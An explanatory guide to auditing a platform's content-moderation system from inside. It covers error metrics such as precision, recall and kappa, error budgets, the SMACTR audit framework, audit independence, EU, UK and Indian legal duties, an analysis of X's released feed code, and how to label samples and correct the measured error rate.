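# Auditing content-moderation systems from inside the platform

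## What a moderation system does and what an audit of it examines

Content moderation means enforcing an online platform's rules about what users may post. The platform may remove a post, show it to fewer people, cover it with a warning or suspend the account behind it. A moderation system is everything that goes into those decisions: the written rules, the models that score posts, the thresholds at which software acts, the human reviewers and the appeals process. Auditors examine the whole system over a stated period to find out how often, and where, it fails to meet a stated standard.

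By late 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day, according to the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review some of its decisions. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, cites this figure in its overview *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023). Auditors can't recheck every decision at that rate, so they have to work from records and samples.

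### One post, from rule to restoration

A hypothetical platform removes 1,000,000 posts a month under its harassment rule and has declared that at most 3% of those removals may be wrong, which gives it an error budget of 30,000 posts a month. A user shares a photograph of a library poster for an author's reading and writes, "Go and tell her what you think of her. She's there until six." The post may be a fan's joke or a call for a crowd to go and abuse the author.

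A moderation system starts with a written rule. Ofcom spent two years talking to six services, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and found that some supplement their public rules with more detailed internal guidelines, which may be unpublished. Suppose the public rule bans encouraging others to harass someone, and the guideline tells reviewers to treat any mention of a target's whereabouts as encouragement. A reviewer who follows the guideline can then remove a post that the rule allows. To catch this, an auditor needs dated versions of both texts.

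Next, people label old posts as breaking the rule or not, and the platform uses those labels to train a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. Labellers disagree most about implied abuse, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a research survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026). Platforms can use language models as labellers instead, but these have their own biases. In work that the survey covers, Flan-T5 labelled too few posts as abusive and GPT-3.5 too many. A classifier trained on such labels learns the same bias. A useful record for auditors lists every label, including those that were outvoted, with who or what assigned it and the guideline version used.

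When the user uploads the photograph, software compares it with a database of known forbidden material. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), explain that the software compares hashes, which are short strings computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so moderation generally needs perceptual hashes, which capture features such as shapes and corners and still match after a crop or a watermark. That tolerance also permits false matches, and a malicious user can craft a forbidden-looking image whose hash equals that of a harmless one. Matching also misses some copies. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook counted at least 1.5 million attempts to upload the attacker's video in 24 hours and blocked about 1.2 million at upload, so some 300,000 got past this step. The log should show which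 database entry matched and who added it, since one bad entry causes the same error on every copy.

The library poster matches nothing, and the post goes live. A classifier scores it at 0.87. The effect of that score depends on the thresholds someone has set. On the invented platform, software removes anything above 0.95, sends anything from 0.70 to 0.95 to a reviewer and leaves the rest alone, so this post goes to a reviewer. With a removal threshold of 0.85, software would have removed it within seconds, without anyone looking at it. A wrongful removal at this step can come from a bad score or a badly placed threshold. These problems need different fixes, and an auditor can tell them apart only if the log includes the score, the model version and the threshold in force at the time.

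Some platforms also use a large language model here. Its instructions (the prompt) include the text of the rule, and it can produce a written reason with its verdict. Kath and colleagues say these models are too slow and expensive to run on every post, so platforms typically keep them for grey cases that smaller models handle badly. They also report that one model can rate the same implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt and neutral under another, so the log should include the prompt as well. The written reason is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may not match what produced the verdict.

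The post now waits for a reviewer. According to Ofcom, Meta orders its queue by how likely a post is to break a rule, how fast it is spreading and how severe the harm would be. A low-ranked post can stay up for hours, so if this one is a real call to harass, the reading may be over before anyone opens the case. The reviewer may also see the sentence without the photograph and mistake a joke for a threat. The record of this stage is the decision, the time it took and, ideally, a copy of what was on the reviewer's screen.

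Suppose the reviewer removes the post. The platform sends the user a notice, which the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, calls a statement of reasons. If the notice names the wrong rule, the user will contest the wrong violation. The user appeals, explaining that the author is a friend, and a second reviewer upholds the removal or restores the post. A second reviewer who works from the same faulty guideline will probably repeat the mistake, so the appeal file should include the user's explanation as well as the outcome. Platforms also restore posts without an appeal when they discover a fault of their own. These faults can occur without anyone making a misjudgement. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. The platform should log the cause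 of such restorations and every post affected.

Removed posts leave a long trail of records, but unflagged posts leave almost none, because reviewers normally see only what a classifier or a user has flagged. If the classifier scores a real call to harassment at 0.40 and no user reports it, there is no review, notice or appeal. An auditor who reads only case files will therefore learn a lot about wrongful removals but almost nothing about missed violations.

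### Precision, recall and prevalence

Take 100 posts, and suppose that the auditor knows the right answer for every one of them.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Left up | 11 | 79 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 posts break a rule against harassment, and the system removes 10 posts, 9 of which break the rule. Prevalence is the share of posts that break the rule, here 20%. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system removed, here 9 of 20, or 45%. The one harmless post removed is a wrongful removal, or false positive, and the 11 violating posts still up are missed violations, or false negatives. A platform that publishes only its precision looks careful, even though more than half of the harassing posts are still up.

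Suppose a lower threshold makes the system remove 30 posts, 18 of which break the rule. Recall doubles to 90%, but precision falls to 60% because 12 of the removed posts are harmless. A better model can improve both figures at once, but for any given model someone has to choose how many errors of one kind to accept in exchange for fewer of the other.

Precision also depends on how rare violations are. The looser system removes 12 of 80 harmless posts, or 15%. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 posts of which 100 break the rule, it would remove 90 violating posts and 1,485 harmless ones. Precision would drop to about 6%, although the classifier has not changed. Real violations are rarer still. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Facebook measures prevalence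 by views, so a violating post that a million people see counts for more than one that nobody sees.

The same report gives precision across all rules as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. On the invented platform, 91% would mean 90,000 wrongful removals a month, three times the error budget. Meta had earlier reported its mistakes as a share of everything posted, saying it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. The two statements are compatible because precision is based on removals alone. The second sounds far better, but 0.1% of even 100 billion posts is 100 million.

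An overall precision figure is also a poor guide to precision under any one rule. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so its overall precision mostly reflects spam. To count its mistakes, Meta therefore measures precision for each harm separately and adds up the resulting counts, rather than multiplying overall precision by total removals.

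Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a proactive rate, which is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. Readers of transparency reports easily mistake this rate for recall. If the classifier found all 9 of the violating posts removed in the table before anyone reported them, the proactive rate is 100%, but recall is still 45%.

A change in measurement can shift any of these figures. Measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

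### How much of the work software now does

Software has long found most of what large platforms remove. According to YouTube figures cited by Ofcom, automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2023. Deciding what to do with a post is a separate step from finding it, and the share of decisions that software makes alone has varied widely from rule to rule. At Pinterest in late 2022, fully automated tools accounted for 99% of deactivations for spam and 3% of those for self-harm.

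In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would "deploy more advanced AI systems across our apps" and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the systems as tools built on large language models. Meta said each system must first consistently outperform current methods, but it gave no target for the share of review that AI would take over.

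The percentages come from a Financial Times report in June, which other outlets relayed with small differences. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta is looking to replace more than 90% of its content review workload "for specific content formats" by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the figure as nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain content types, and adds that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that earlier replacement to 2025. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the figure to staff, but the article itself refers to tasks. The planned 90% is therefore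 a share of the review work on some formats, not of jobs or of all content on Meta's platforms.

Meta defends the change by citing its own tests, in which the language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some Meta employees blame the change for wrongful removals. The 13% figure is hard to interpret without the reviewers' error rate, and because it is an average, the models could still do worse than reviewers on some rules or in some languages. According to The Decoder, the models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may repeat the reviewers' habitual mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls the change promising and asks for more assessment, openness about the findings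 and independent oversight while it is under way.

### Who writes the rules and who answers for the errors

An auditor of platform governance examines who writes the rules, who sets the thresholds and who answers for the errors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that expert teams set the policies, train the models, validate their performance and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but it does not list setting thresholds among these tasks. Lowering the invented platform's removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 would change what its users can say at least as much as a new sentence in the harassment rule, and no user would see the change. Gorwa and colleagues warn that automation can hide the political nature of decisions about speech in this way. An auditor should therefore ask who approved the threshold, on what evidence, and who has to act if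 wrongful removals exceed 3%.

### What makes an examination an audit

Platforms constantly check their own work. For the precision figures above, people at Meta relabel samples of the content it acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. Routine quality checks like this usually take the guideline and the threshold as given, and the team that runs the system often runs the check. Auditors also examine the check itself, asking who drew the sample, whether the labellers knew the original decision and whether the guideline matched the rule.

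An appeal is even narrower, because it settles only whether one post should be restored. If the library post is restored, it counts as one of the 30,000 wrongful removals that the platform's budget allows that month, but no one learns the rate of wrongful removals from it.

Audits differ in who conducts them. In an internal audit, people inside the company examine the system with access to its records and staff. In a commissioned external audit, which the DSA requires of the largest platforms, the company hires an outside firm. Independent outside auditors, often journalists or academics, have no contract with the company and may work without its help. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls these first-, second- and third-party audits. Some arrangements fall between these types. For example, Meta's *Getting better at measurement* describes work with the Data Transparency Advisory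 Group, a panel of outside academics, on whether Meta's method of measuring enforcement was sound.

Auditors with more access to a platform's records tend to be less independent of the company. An internal auditor can look up the library post's score, the threshold and the guideline in force that day, but works for the company that made the decision. An outside researcher is independent but may see only that the post has disappeared. A firm hired by the company may also get the records, but the company is paying it.

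The AI Now Institute doubts that audits work without a clear standard of harm, and expects those that lack one to become box-ticking exercises. It cites Cathy O'Neil, the founder of one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, who said that she would never take on "auditing Facebook" because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. The institute has more respect for regulators' inspections that test a company against one clearly stated rule. Auditors could meet its objection by asking a narrow question, such as whether more than 3% of last month's harassment removals were wrong, provided that "wrong" has first been defined.

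## Setting the audit's mandate, independence and scope

An internal audit starts with a mandate, a short document in which the company's leadership states what the auditors should find out, which records and staff they can consult, and who will receive the findings. Without a mandate, the auditors depend on the goodwill of the team they are examining. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written by a group most of whom worked at Google, provides a plan for the audit itself. Its framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is a document that the audit collects or produces.

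Raji and colleagues designed these stages for auditing a product before launch, while the company could still abandon it. A moderation system is already live, but the platform keeps changing it, so auditors can run all five stages once on the whole system and then, in a lighter form, on each major new version.

### The five stages, applied to a harassment classifier

During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for, which declared principles it has to meet and whom it could hurt, and they look at similar systems elsewhere. They do very little work on the system itself at this stage. The product team supplies its requirements document and a statement of principles. The auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which grades the severity of the possible harms. For a harassment classifier, the assessment has to cover both the targets of abusive posts and people whose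 harmless posts look abusive, such as someone who quotes a threat to condemn it. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups in this review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. On the invented platform, an outsider might have pointed out that fans routinely announce authors' whereabouts.

Mapping still involves no testing. The auditors draw a diagram of the system, list who is responsible for each part, review the design history and interview the people involved. Raji and colleagues draw on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's point that decisions can each be correct locally and still combine into a failure. Suppose the policy staff chose the broad guideline about a target's whereabouts because it is quick to apply, engineers trained the classifier on the reviewers' decisions, and a third team lowered the removal threshold to 0.85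 to clear a queue. Each team had a reason, but software would now remove the library post without anyone reading it. Interviews can reveal such a chain of decisions even if each team's own metrics look fine.

In the collection stage, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that should already exist. These include the datasheet, which describes how a team gathered its training data, and the model card, which describes a model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups. The datasheet for a harassment classifier should show who labelled the posts, in which languages and under which guideline. Such documents are often scattered or missing, so the auditors may have to write them or make the product team do it.

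The auditors do most of the testing in the fourth step. They write inputs designed to make the system fail, starting with the failures they judged most serious during mapping. They might submit "She's there until six" with and without the poster, insults between friends, and threats that contain no abusive word. These tests can show that a failure happens but not how often, because the auditors chose difficult posts. To estimate the rate, they need a random sample of real decisions.

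In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations from the first stage and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. They also assemble a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that later readers can reconstruct the key decisions. They summarize the file in a report for the leadership. For the harassment classifier, the outcome might be a corrected guideline, a retrained model or an end to automatic removal under that rule.

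In the last four stages, the auditors use a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a systematic list from safety engineering of what could go wrong, why, and with what result. They start it during mapping, update it with the test results and finish it in reflection. They rank each risk by combining its likelihood with its severity. For the invented platform, part of the list might look like this.

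| Possible failure | Cause | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly mention of someone's whereabouts removed | Guideline broader than the rule | User loses a harmless post | High | Medium | High |
| Veiled call to harass scores below 0.70 | Training labels miss implied abuse | A crowd confronts the target | Medium | High | High |
| Every copy of a harmless image removed | Wrong entry in the matching database | Thousands of wrongful removals at once | Low | High | Medium |
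| Notice names the wrong rule | Faulty template | User contests the wrong violation | Medium | Low | Low |

A team that built its list from past complaints would probably leave out the second row, because missed violations rarely have a case file. Interviews and tests can fill that gap.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They regard internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks, and they leave open which systems deserve an audit. The evidence for their framework is fairly thin. It rests on analogies with aviation, medical devices and finance, and both worked examples, a smile detector for photo booths and a screening tool for child abuse, are invented. Raji and colleagues did not measure whether a company that follows the framework's five stages makes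 fewer mistakes.

### Who should do the auditing

The team that runs the moderation system knows it best, and can query every log and explain why a threshold moved on a particular day. But if it audited the system, it would be reporting on its own work, often to the managers who set its launch dates and cost targets. This can bias an audit even if everyone is honest, because analysts usually check an unwelcome figure more carefully than a welcome one.

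A separate risk or compliance team has no moderation targets to meet. It can ask for documents and call meetings, but it often needs the engineers to run its queries, and then it sees only the data they extract. The pressure on it is mostly legal. A written finding that 5% of removals were wrong could reach a regulator, which gives compliance staff a reason to prefer vague wording. They may also have approved the process they are auditing.

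Internal audit reports to the board or to its audit committee. In finance, according to Raji and colleagues, internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to information, people, records and outsourced operations, and the head of internal audit decides how much evidence a conclusion needs. Access to outsourced operations is especially useful on platforms whose reviewers work for vendors. However, few internal auditors have the expertise to read a training pipeline. They are also employees, and a board that dislikes their findings can cut their budget.

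It is probably best to split the work. The moderation team supplies the records and explains them. Internal audit draws the sample and writes the conclusions, borrowing an engineer from another product if necessary. Compliance staff check the findings against the law. The moderation team can correct factual errors in the draft and attach a reply, but it can't veto the report.

### Legal duties to check from within

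The DSA puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Article 41, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires each of them to have a compliance function that is independent of operations, with "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the company's management body. *DSA Recital 99*, in the law's explanatory preamble, adds that the head of compliance should report directly to management.

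Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), as adopted, sets out much of what the internal audit function has to oversee. Very large platforms must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how content moderation systems influence the risks, and the platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The listed risks include both the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, so missed violations and wrongful removals are both relevant. The Act sets no maximum error rate. Article 37 separately requires a yearly audit by an outside firm.

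In the UK, Ofcom recommends measures in codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. A provider that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover, and one that takes another route must record how it meets those duties. The June 2026 consolidation of Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) includes these governance measures:

- The most senior governance body of a large service reviews risk management every year (measure A1).
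- Every service names a person who is accountable to that body for compliance (A2).
- A large service with several kinds of risk has an internal monitoring and assurance function, which checks independently that its safety measures work. The function reports to the governing body or an audit committee, and an existing internal audit team can do the job (A4).

Under Measure C4, Ofcom wants large or multi-risk services to set and record targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation decisions, and to measure their performance against those targets. Each platform chooses its own figures, so the invented platform could use its 3% error budget as part of its accuracy target. However, the codes cover only illegal content and UK users, and a platform's harassment rule usually prohibits more than the criminal law does.

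The codes have changed quickly. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists one version that was in force only from 30 September to 2 November 2026. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), submitted in May, did not change the governance measures. They added a measure on software that detects intimate images shared without consent, under which providers review the balance between precision and recall at least every six months and keep a written record of it. New crisis-response measures took effect on 2 November, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The June consolidation, published as a draft, includes both sets of changes and keeps the governance measures. On 16 November, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) announced further additions, which still have to pass through Parliament.

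India's rule is the most explicit about the tools themselves. Rule 4(4) of the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* requires large social media services to periodically review automated tools that detect depictions of rape or child sexual abuse, or exact copies of material already taken down after an official order. The review must cover the tools' accuracy, fairness, tendency towards bias and discrimination, and effects on privacy and security. A harassment classifier would normally fall outside the rule, although the same review would suit one well.

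In February 2026 the government replaced a duty to "endeavour to deploy" such measures with a stronger duty to deploy "appropriate technical measures", according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. A platform can therefore no longer avoid the review by saying it tried and failed to build the tools. The ministry then proposed more amendments, mainly about compliance with its own directions and the oversight of digital media. Comments were due by 14 April, according to MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), so auditors in India should check the latest consolidated rules.

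### What inside access adds

Internal audits would matter less if outsiders could get the same answers from published code. X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its feed software in much detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, reported in November how much an outside auditor can learn from that release. The software selects and ranks posts for the For You feed. It also contains filters that keep posts out of the feed, but it doesn't decide which posts X deletes.

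The release has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in order, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They first used X's public statements to pick the components worth inspecting. They then started from the code that assembles a user's timeline, set aside anything the published pipeline never reaches, and traced each remaining signal back to its source. Some traces ended in code they could read, and others ended at a model, service, list or setting that the public code depends on but X did not release. They graded each component by how much an outsider can learn about it. The last column below adds what an auditor inside the company could ask for.

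| Grade | What the release shows | Example from X | What an internal auditor could request |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Logic and values | Posts older than 48 hours drop out | Proof that the live code matches |
| II | Logic, but not the values in use | 30 ranking weights, all 0.0 by default | Live settings and their change history |
| III | Only the call to a hidden service | Labels from Grok, X's language model | Prompts, model version and stored labels |
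| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra distribution | Selection criteria and the list's owner |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends. The components that filter and rank posts fall mostly into the two lowest grades. For example, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The published code has these filters switched off by default, and outsiders can't tell whether X runs them. The release also doesn't define "spam", so outsiders can't check how often that filter hides legitimate posts. X published the training code for an older abuse classifier but not the trained model, and nothing in the released pipeline calls the classifier.

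The search also found 36 references to missing settings in code left over from 2023. These looked like further dead ends until Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 pipeline no longer reaches that code. Without this check, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had apparently retired.

Their findings describe the released code, which X last updated in September 2025, and can't show how any mechanism affects real users. They did not analyse the separate, rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

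An auditor inside X could probably settle most of the 13 questions with a few database queries and conversations. But old code can mislead internal auditors too, so they should confirm that a model or filter is live before they test it. Language models are harder to audit because running one again on the same post may produce a different label, even with the original prompt and weights. The platform therefore has to store each label when the model produces it.

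### Choosing the slice and the error budget

The invented platform's board has asked whether more than 3% of its harassment removals were wrong. The auditors first define those removals as all public posts that the platform removed under version 4 of its harassment rule during October, in every language and on every product, whether software or a reviewer made the decision. That gives the 1,000,000 removals. If the rule had changed on 15 October, they would have needed two slices, because the same post could have been a correct removal on the 14th and a wrongful one on the 16th. Each removed post counts once, even if the platform later restored it. Comparing the budget with those reversals is a separate check.

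A slice this broad can hide a serious problem. Suppose 20,000 of the removals were in one smaller language, and a quarter of those, 5,000, were wrong. If 25,000 of the other 980,000 were also wrong, the total would be 30,000, exactly on budget, even though speakers of the smaller language faced an error rate about ten times everyone else's. The auditors should therefore also name the narrower slices they will report separately, such as each major language and the removals that software made alone.

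The 3% is a value judgement, and the people who make it should see how many more rule-breaking posts a stricter figure would leave up. Suppose the platform removes 1,000,000 posts a month at its present threshold, and 30,000 of those removals are wrong. With a higher threshold it would remove 900,000, of which 1%, or 9,000, would be wrong. That would spare 21,000 harmless posts a month but leave up 79,000 more posts that break the rule, nearly four for every post spared. The leadership might reject that trade for harassment, where a missed post can lead a crowd to someone's home, and accept it for a rule against swearing. It might also argue that an appeal can restore a post, whereas no one can undo abuse that the target has already read. But an appeal doesn't help if it restores the library post after the reading has ended.

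Raji and colleagues point to safety engineering, where a risk counts as tolerable below a stated level, and suggest similar standards for ethical harms, though they call this a challenging problem. The platform should not set the level at the system's current performance, because the audit would then test only whether the system has got worse. It also needs to limit missed violations as well as wrongful removals. Otherwise the moderation team could meet any limit on wrongful removals by removing only the most blatant posts. The executive accountable for the system should propose both limits, and the board or its audit committee should approve them.

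### What to preserve

Evidence disappears quickly. Users delete posts, engineers overwrite settings, and routine clean-ups erase old logs. Before they look at any results, the auditors should order the platform to keep the usual records of each decision, from the dated rule and guideline, through the score, threshold and prompt, to the appeal file. The order should also cover material that routine logs may leave out:

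- each removed post as it stood at the time of the decision, with its images and the conversation around it;
- a working copy of the model, since a version number is little use once the files are gone;
- the time of every threshold change during October and the test group each user was in, because platforms often run different settings for different users;
- the reviewers' training material, with dates;
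- the stored outputs of any language model;
- a random sample of the posts that the system left up, taken every day.

Some of this material is sensitive, and privacy law may limit how long the platform can keep it. The preservation order should therefore specify who can open the files and when the platform will delete them.

### Why the plan comes before the data

Samples vary by chance, so auditors who can choose which slice to report after seeing the results have a good chance of finding one that passes. Suppose the audit allows at most 3% of removals to be wrongful, and the true rate is 4%. A random sample of 500 removals would contain 20 wrongful ones on average, but there is about a 15% chance that it would contain 15 or fewer and appear to pass. If a team draws such a sample from each of ten slices, all with a true rate of 4%, and reports only the best result, the chance of an apparent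 pass rises to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

A flexible sample size creates the same problem. A team could check posts a hundred at a time and stop as soon as the running rate dips below 3%. The team can also end up raising the error budget, because 3.5% seems much more reasonable to people who have just measured 3.4%. None of this requires bad faith. Someone may have a good reason to suggest leaving out a week when a bug inflated the errors, but no one can judge that reason fairly once they know that the week decides the result.

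Before drawing the October sample, the auditors should write down the slices, the sample size, the budget and the rule for deciding whether the system has passed, and give the dated plan to the audit committee. They can use September's removals for a trial run, to learn how long each review takes and how often labellers disagree, as long as they keep those posts out of the October estimate. If they have to change the plan, for example because a logging fault lost four days of records, they should report the change, the reason and, where possible, the results under both the original and revised plans.

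## Deciding what counts as a wrong decision

The audit plan specifies which removals the auditors will examine and how many errors among them are acceptable. It also needs a reference standard, a fixed version of the rule and a procedure for applying it, so that everyone judges removals by the same criteria.

### A misapplied rule and a bad rule

Suppose that of the 1,000,000 posts the invented platform removed in October, 16,000 broke neither the public rule nor the internal guideline. Another 40,000, like the library post, were friendly mentions of someone's whereabouts, which the public rule allows but the guideline told reviewers to remove. A further 30,000 came from targets of abuse who quoted it to complain. The public rule bans these posts because it has no exception for quotation, and many people would call that a bad rule.

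An audit against the guideline would find that 1.6% of removals were wrong, well within the 3% error budget. The figure would be 5.6% against the public rule and 8.6% against a better rule that let people quote their abusers.

The error budget should use the public rule, because users can read it and the moderation team has to enforce it. Meta uses this standard when it counts false positives, which it defines as removals of content that complied with its Community Standards. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, likewise defines "wrong" as inconsistent with the platform's own frozen policy and says that this isn't a claim about what the policy ought to be. Relabelling posts can't settle whether the quotation ban is a good idea, which depends on evidence about harm and on values. Auditors should still count those 30,000 posts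 and report them separately to the people who write the rules.

A weakness of this standard is that a platform can improve its score by rewriting the rule. If the invented platform copied its guideline into the public rule, 40,000 wrongful removals a month would count as correct, but no posts would be restored. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would expose this. Pinterest's experts relabel the same set of posts under the old and new versions of a policy and count how many posts get a different label. Pinterest does this to prepare for policy changes, but an auditor could use the same count to tell whether a score improved because of better enforcement or a broader rule.

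### Freezing the rule, the evidence and the burden of doubt

Agarwal and colleagues require a second review of a removal to use the same policy version, evidence and decision bar (how sure a reviewer must be before removing a post) as the first. If the moderation team removes posts when in doubt but the audit's reviewers restore them, the audit will count that difference in caution as error.

It is harder to limit a review to the evidence available at the time than to the rule in force at the time. Suppose a crowd did turn up at the library and shout at the author. A reviewer who knows this will probably judge the removal correct, even if nothing in the post called for it. The user's later explanation that the author is a friend is also new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues would treat a decision that considers it as a new decision, which doesn't show that the original was wrong.

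The platform, however, held the photograph of the poster from the start, even if the reviewer's screen didn't show it. It seems right to judge the system on everything the platform held, since failing to show reviewers part of a post is one of the faults an audit should find. On that basis, the library removal was wrong regardless of what the user said on appeal.

Reviewers will be unable to judge some posts because a linked video or the surrounding conversation is no longer available. They need a separate label for these posts. If 20 removals in a sample of 1,000 are undecidable, the auditors should report the error rate both with and without those 20 counted as wrong. The two rates will differ by two percentage points.

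### Labelling the sample

The reviewers who label the sample should not see the original decision, the classifier's score or the result of any appeal, since each hints at an answer. If the sample contains only removed posts, reviewers will soon work out the original decision anyway, so the auditors should mix in posts that the platform left up and exclude those from the estimate.

Two reviewers then label each post independently, and neither should have handled it before. If they disagree, an expert decides and records which words of the public rule the decision is based on. Meta uses a third ordinary reviewer to break ties, which would remove some careless mistakes but not a misreading that all three had learned. Pinterest relies on subject-matter experts, who are highly trained and rank above its ordinary reviewers but below the people who write the policy.

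Experts should also label a random sample of the posts on which both reviewers agreed. Otherwise they will never see the library post, since two reviewers trained on the faulty guideline would both approve its removal.

Finally, the auditors mix test items with known answers into the queue to catch reviewers who are tired or have drifted from the standard. Pinterest keeps a "Golden Set" of expert-labelled posts for this kind of check, ties every label to a fixed policy version, and adds posts unlike those already in the set. This makes the set good for revealing weaknesses, but Tian and colleagues note that it over-represents rare and borderline content, so a reviewer's error rate on it won't match their rate on ordinary posts.

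### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 of the October removals.

| | Reviewer B: removal correct | Reviewer B: removal wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: removal correct | 900 | 30 | 930 |
| Reviewer A: removal wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 removals, or 94%. That sounds excellent, but most removals are correct, so two people who answered at random in these proportions would also agree most of the time. Both would say "correct" on 0.93 × 0.93 of the posts and "wrong" on 0.07 × 0.07, which adds up to about 87%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

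kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

In the table, at least one of the two reviewers called 100 removals wrong, but both did so for only 40 of them. The error rate is 4% if a removal counts as wrong only when both reviewers say so, and 10% if one is enough. If the experts decide that 20 of the 60 disputed removals were wrong, the measured rate is 6%.

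Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the same reviewers still disagreed on 60 posts, 30 in each direction, but the other 940 were divided evenly between "correct" and "wrong", agreement would still be 94% but kappa would be 0.88. Comparing kappas between rules with very different error rates is therefore risky.

Tian and colleagues treat low kappa as a sign of ambiguous policy or failed training. High kappa doesn't guarantee correct labels, though. When reviewers agree with each other but not with the experts, they have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way, and the platform needs to retrain everyone on that point.

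### Correcting the rate for labelling mistakes

Even after expert adjudication, some labels are wrong, and these errors distort the measured rate in a predictable way. Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of wrongful removals that the labelling procedure labels as wrongful, say 0.90. Specificity is the share of correct removals that it labels as correct, say 0.99.

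The measured rate combines wrongful removals that the procedure caught with correct removals that it mislabelled:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

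With a measured rate of 6%, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.89, or about 5.6%. If 562 of 10,000 removals are truly wrong, the procedure catches 90% of them (about 506) and mislabels 1% of the 9,438 correct ones (about 94). It therefore labels about 600 removals as wrong, which matches the measured 6%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and shows that labelling mistakes make low rates look higher and high rates look lower. With the figures above, the effect changes direction at a true rate of about 9%, so a platform whose true rate was exactly 3% would measure about 3.7% and appear to exceed its budget.

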